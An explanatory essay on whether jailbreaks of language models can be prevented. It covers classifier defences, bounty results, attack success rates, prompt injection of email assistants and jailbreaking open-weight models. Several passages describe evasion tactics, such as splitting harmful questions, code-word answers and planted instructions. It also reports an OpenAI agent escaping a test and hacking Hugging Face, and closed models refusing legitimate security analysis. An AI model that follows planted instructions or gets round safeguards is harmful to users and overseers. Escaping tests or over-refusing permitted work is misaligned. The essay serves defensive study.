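- KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training. The original opponent then never won, but after further training against the defended program it won 92% of games. This took only 8% of the computation spent on the defence.
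- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. The final version reliably beat the opponents from earlier rounds, but a new opponent won 81% of games after training with less than 5% of the program's computation.
- They built a program on a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's design was to blame. It lost 78% of games to an adapted version of the original opponent.

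The opponents could query the program for its response to any position, but they didn't have its weights or gradients. So discrete moves and secret weights together were not enough to make the program robust, even though it was superhuman at its task.

The defences did make attacks harder. When the program that had been through nine rounds examined 4,096 positions before each move instead of 512, the new opponent's win rate fell from 81% to 4%. Another opponent still won 42% of games when the program examined 65,536 positions. Defending against any one known attack also took little computation. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so Tseng and colleagues think faster ways of finding attacks might eventually make a Go program robust.

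They infer that more open-ended tasks will probably be harder still. That is reasonable for tasks in which the system must always act well, but a chatbot can decline to answer, while the Go program KataGo has to respond to every trap with a move.

### Whether a model can simply never produce harmful content

Some researchers argue that jailbreaks are easier to prevent than adversarial examples because a language model can refuse. A classifier must recognize guacamole without mislabeling a cat as guacamole, so it cannot solve the problem by never using that label. A language model does not need to give instructions for making explosives, so its developer can aim for a model that never gives them, whatever the prompt, and accept some needless refusals to be safe.

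Rando and colleagues reply to this objection that the same knowledge can take many forms. In particular, a user can split a harmful task into questions that each look harmless, and the model may supply everything needed to assemble the complete instructions without ever writing them out.

The reply is a good argument against the claim that refusing certain outputs will prevent all harm. It is weaker evidence that jailbreaks are adversarial examples, because a model that correctly answers an innocent chemistry question has not made a mistake, unlike a classifier that labels a picture of a cat as guacamole. Someone could still combine correct answers from a perfectly robust model to cause harm, as they could with information from a library. They would also have to know which questions to ask and how to put the answers together, which the people who most need a model's help are the least likely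 to know.

One way to build a model that never produces certain content is to detect internal signals that precede a harmful answer and intervene. Rando and colleagues note that detectors for altered images relied on similar ideas, and attackers got past them. Circuit Breakers, one of the two jailbreak defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, works this way. Its failure counts against this method more than against the objection, which concerns what the model has to achieve, by whatever method.

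The strength of the objection depends on how many harmless requests resemble harmful ones. In biology, developers can refuse a great deal without losing much business. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that he had asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, and that it treated this as a biology question and passed him to a less capable model. He found it annoying, but few customers pay for answers about fermentation. In cybersecurity, legitimate programming often looks much like preparation for an attack, and much of the companies' revenue comes from programming. Developers there have to separate harmful requests from harmless ones fairly precisely, much as an image classifier has to separate cats from guacamole.

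## Whether classifiers and deployment change the outcome

Adam Gleave worked on adversarial robustness for a decade and argued for much of that time that attackers had the advantage. In July 2026 he told The Cognitive Revolution that he had changed his mind about one kind of misuse, in which a language model gives someone detailed help with a harmful project over many messages. He now thinks defenders can win there "with the right technologies".

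One of his reasons is that developers can layer their defences. An attacker has to get past the model's own training, separate filters and account monitoring, and keep getting past them. His other reason is that harmful help requires sustained cooperation. An attack on an image classifier only has to flip a label, whereas an attack on a language model has to get the model to understand the harmful aim and assist with it for thousands of tokens without any monitor detecting it.

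Both reasons could hold even if the models themselves are as fragile as image classifiers. The need for cooperation also gives a defender something to look for. To help someone make a weapon, a language model's answer has to contain the instructions, whereas a picture of a cat that a classifier labels as guacamole contains nothing that looks like guacamole. The attacker can have the model disguise the instructions, but only in a way the attacker can undo.

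### Anthropic's safeguard classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used two classifiers to guard Anthropic's Claude. They listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. One classifier screens the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as Claude writes it and can stop it partway.

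They then offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak. About 183 people made a serious attempt, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. Nobody achieved a full success, which meant using one technique to get answers to all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

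The system that resisted human experts in that contest also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and blocked 95% of a set of automated attacks, but people had not spent thousands of hours trying to break it. So in early 2025 Anthropic had not yet shown that a system customers could use would also resist human experts.

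A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a system that did both. They had found that attackers could beat separate screening of prompts and answers by splitting a harmful question into pieces across a long prompt, or by having the model answer in code words that looked harmless without the question. Their new classifier evaluates the whole exchange together. This takes more compute, so a first check that needs little compute screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a second that needs more. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to internal signals that the main model computes anyway. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second check.

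The table shows how four versions performed against paid attackers. In a serious break, the model answered more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and in a universal jailbreak it answered all eight.

| System | Attempts | Serious breaks | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate screening of prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
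| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Cheap check, then expensive check | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then expensive check | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The final system withstood about 1,736 hours of attacks while refusing one request in 2,000. This is strong evidence that a usable defence can take a lot of effort to break, but weaker evidence that this version is better than the others. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious breaks on average, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The counts of zero also depend on who was attacking, since experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system with substantial effort and automated tools.

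#### The failure of image detectors

Zou and colleagues dismissed filters like these because detectors of altered images had all failed, and Nasr and colleagues have since broken several filters for language models. But the attackers who beat the image detectors had the detector's weights, or knew enough about its training to build a copy. The people who attacked Anthropic's first system knew its general design but could only send prompts and read answers. Some of the classifiers' success therefore comes from keeping the weights secret, and an attacker who obtained them might do much better.

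An image detector looks for traces of tampering, which an attacker can remove while still getting the image misclassified, whereas a safeguard classifier looks for the harmful content itself, which is what the attacker wants. Disguising that content can make it less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found that two disguising techniques cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. This loss may not last, though, since Gleave cites newer research by Anthropic in which jailbroken frontier models lost almost none of their ability.

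### Layers that fail together

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. If one filter misses half of the attacks that fool the other, 5% get through. If both miss the same attacks, 10% get through, and the second filter stops no additional attacks.

Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that layers of defence are "pretty correlated" in practice, even when their designs differ. One good layer might catch 80% of attacks or more, but each further layer adds less, so he would rather have a few strong defences than many weak ones. He is wary of relying on probes because they use the main model's internal signals, so an attack that distorts those signals could defeat both the probe and the model's own refusals.

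Cunningham and colleagues found that combining a probe with a separate classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe's mistakes overlapped less with the classifier's. This is compatible with Gleave's worry, since a probe can share the weaknesses of the model it reads and still catch attacks that a separate classifier misses.

If Gleave could have only one layer of defense, he would choose a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning as well as its answer. His team can usually jailbreak the model, but struggles to stop it from writing out the harmful plan in its reasoning. That advantage may shrink. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

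### Attempts, accounts and patches

A company that hosts its own model can also limit how often anyone attacks it. Gray Swan runs public contests in breaking AI models. In November 2026 its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimated that a single attempt to break OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

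| Model and topic | One attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 7% | 25% | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 14% | 44% | 95% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google), chemical | 5.7% | 25% | 69% | over 99% |

With the same model and classifiers, an attacker has about a 7% chance of success if the company closes the account after five attempts and a 76% chance if it allows a hundred.

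Real attempts are not independent. A prompt that failed once will probably fail again, which lowers the true figures, but an attacker who learns from each refusal does better over time. Results from Gray Swan's contest of 16 to 27 November suggest that skill matters a great deal. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% succeeded. If everyone had the same 2.8% chance each time, 94% of those who tried a hundred times would have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever did. Some of the rest may have given up early, but a few skilled people probably account for many of the successes.

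An attacker also needs more than one success to build a weapon. Sharma and colleagues point out that a beginner needs correct answers at many steps and cannot tell which answers are correct. Their most successful attacker got full detail on six questions out of ten. If each step had a 60% chance of success and allowed no second tries, the chance of getting ten steps in a row right would be about 0.6%. Developers concentrate on universal jailbreaks because they remove this protection, since a technique that worked at one step will probably work at the next.

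#### Bans and patches

Closing accounts helps only if new ones are hard to get. Anthropic does not allow accounts in China, yet Gleave says everyone he knows there has one, because resellers supply them. He suggests requiring a deposit of perhaps $500, which the user would lose if banned before spending it. If a company closed each account after five attempts, an attacker would need 20 accounts to make 100 attempts. These would cost almost nothing if accounts were free, but could cost up to $10,000 with Gleave's deposit. OpenAI also makes GPT-6 Astra more cautious with users it considers higher risk.

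Developers can also repair a hosted system after an attack succeeds. Retraining the main model is slow and expensive, but retraining a separate classifier is cheap. Gleave therefore compares a jailbreak to a zero-day, a software flaw the defender does not yet know about. An attacker can exploit it quietly for a while, but heavy use reveals it. Image researchers normally test a fixed defence, so their results do not account for developers' ability to respond.

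Deployment can also introduce weaknesses. In the contest that Sharma and colleagues ran, one apparent universal jailbreak resulted from a programming mistake rather than from fooling the classifiers. The system kept sending up to 128 tokens of an answer after a classifier had flagged it.

### How hard the best systems are to break

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from Gleave's organisation, compared four companies' flagship models in July 2026. The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker. They tried every attack on a few harmful requests and tested the promising ones on more. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of 72 requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear,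 explosives, or cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an attacker would probably have to spend at least $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak this way, if one exists. Even if 1,000 random draws all fail, as many as three in every thousand combinations could still work.

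The gap between the companies is hard to explain if jailbreaks are impossible to prevent. All the companies faced the same attacks, and two stopped them with methods they have largely described in public. But the testers left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which they considered too expensive to run at this scale. Nearly every image defence that failed had also looked good until somebody designed an attack for it.

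The results for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, show why this omission matters. GPT-5.5 also resisted all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that experts at AISI found a universal jailbreak for it. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them, including long tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI may have improved its safeguards between the two tests, but passing a test of fixed attacks does not rule out a jailbreak by experts.

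AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025. Its experts needed 10 minutes and a publicly known attack to break one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse. Another system, released six months later, took them over seven hours and a new attack. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said in *State of Jailbreaks* that breaking the same model took about five hours for biological requests and ten minutes for other harmful ones. He attributes the progress to companies' investment in particular defences, since more capable models were only slightly more robust. He thinks the field is still "a long way from cracking it", because attackers are improving too.

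AISI's attackers continued to succeed in 2026. In February, AISI announced an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest ChatGPT. In July, Gleave said that his team typically needed weeks to find a universal jailbreak in the best systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. These times do not form a trend, because they come from different teams attacking different topics, but both are far longer than ten minutes.

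Gleave thinks such defences already deter some attackers but would not stop a state or a well-funded criminal gang. The evidence supports him on both points. As the history of image classifiers would suggest, no system has become robust in the worst case, but breaking the best ones now takes time and expertise that most would-be attackers lack.

### Prompt injection

The argument from sustained cooperation does not apply when a single wrong action is enough to cause harm. Gleave once received an email from his interviewer's AI assistant and was tempted to reply telling it to send him the most embarrassing email in the account. If he had tried this and it had worked, the assistant would have caused the harm by sending one email.

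Most of the other defences are weaker here too. Forwarding an email is not harmful in itself, so a classifier cannot recognise the attack from the content alone and has to work out whether the user wanted the email sent. Banning the account would punish the victim. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page also gets a new attempt whenever another assistant reads the page. If the instructions worked only 1.4% of the time, they would still succeed against about 14 of 1,000 assistants.

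In spring 2025, Gray Swan and AISI held a contest to make AI agents misbehave in 44 specific ways (Gray Swan, 2025). Participants succeeded in about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%, across 22 models. Newer models may well do better, but a low success rate protects less against an attacker who can reach many users. Developers can limit the damage by requiring the user's approval before an assistant sends or deletes anything, though this makes the assistant less useful.

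### Cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, defenders need much of the same help as attackers, so refusing too many requests also does harm. Gleave gave an example from 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said investigators had to analyse the attack with an openly released model because the closed models refused to help.

Training has made models better at refusing clearly forbidden requests. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ambiguous requests are a different problem, because a thief and the system's owner may ask the same question, and even a perfectly robust classifier could not tell from the words alone which of them was asking.

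Gleave suggests that companies could judge such requests partly by the user's history, and give verified professionals more freedom. Companies would need to cooperate, since some customers reach a model through resellers that do not pass on the customer's identity. He expects some misuse to get through anyway, so hospitals and other organisations will have to install security updates within days. Some now take more than a year.

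### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters, account bans or limits on attempts, which leaves only the defences inside the model. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested those defences on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese model. The model refused every plain harmful request, but three kinds of jailbreak succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. One was a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, which worked unchanged and took about 15 minutes to apply.

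DeepSeek could add filters to its own service, but it cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak an open-weight model. He thinks developers could make such jailbreaks harder by using the training methods of the best closed models, but an attacker with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing.

Strong defences on closed models may therefore only delay misuse. AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI calls this kind of delay an "adaptation buffer", in which governments and companies can prepare before a dangerous ability becomes widely available.

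For open-weight models, Gleave is most hopeful about removing dangerous material from the training data, so that a jailbroken model has little to reveal. OpenAI did this for its open-weight model gpt-oss. An attacker could still teach the model the missing knowledge, but this would take far more resources than removing its refusals. AISI considers the early evidence promising but says it is unclear how precisely developers can remove harmful knowledge without also losing useful knowledge.
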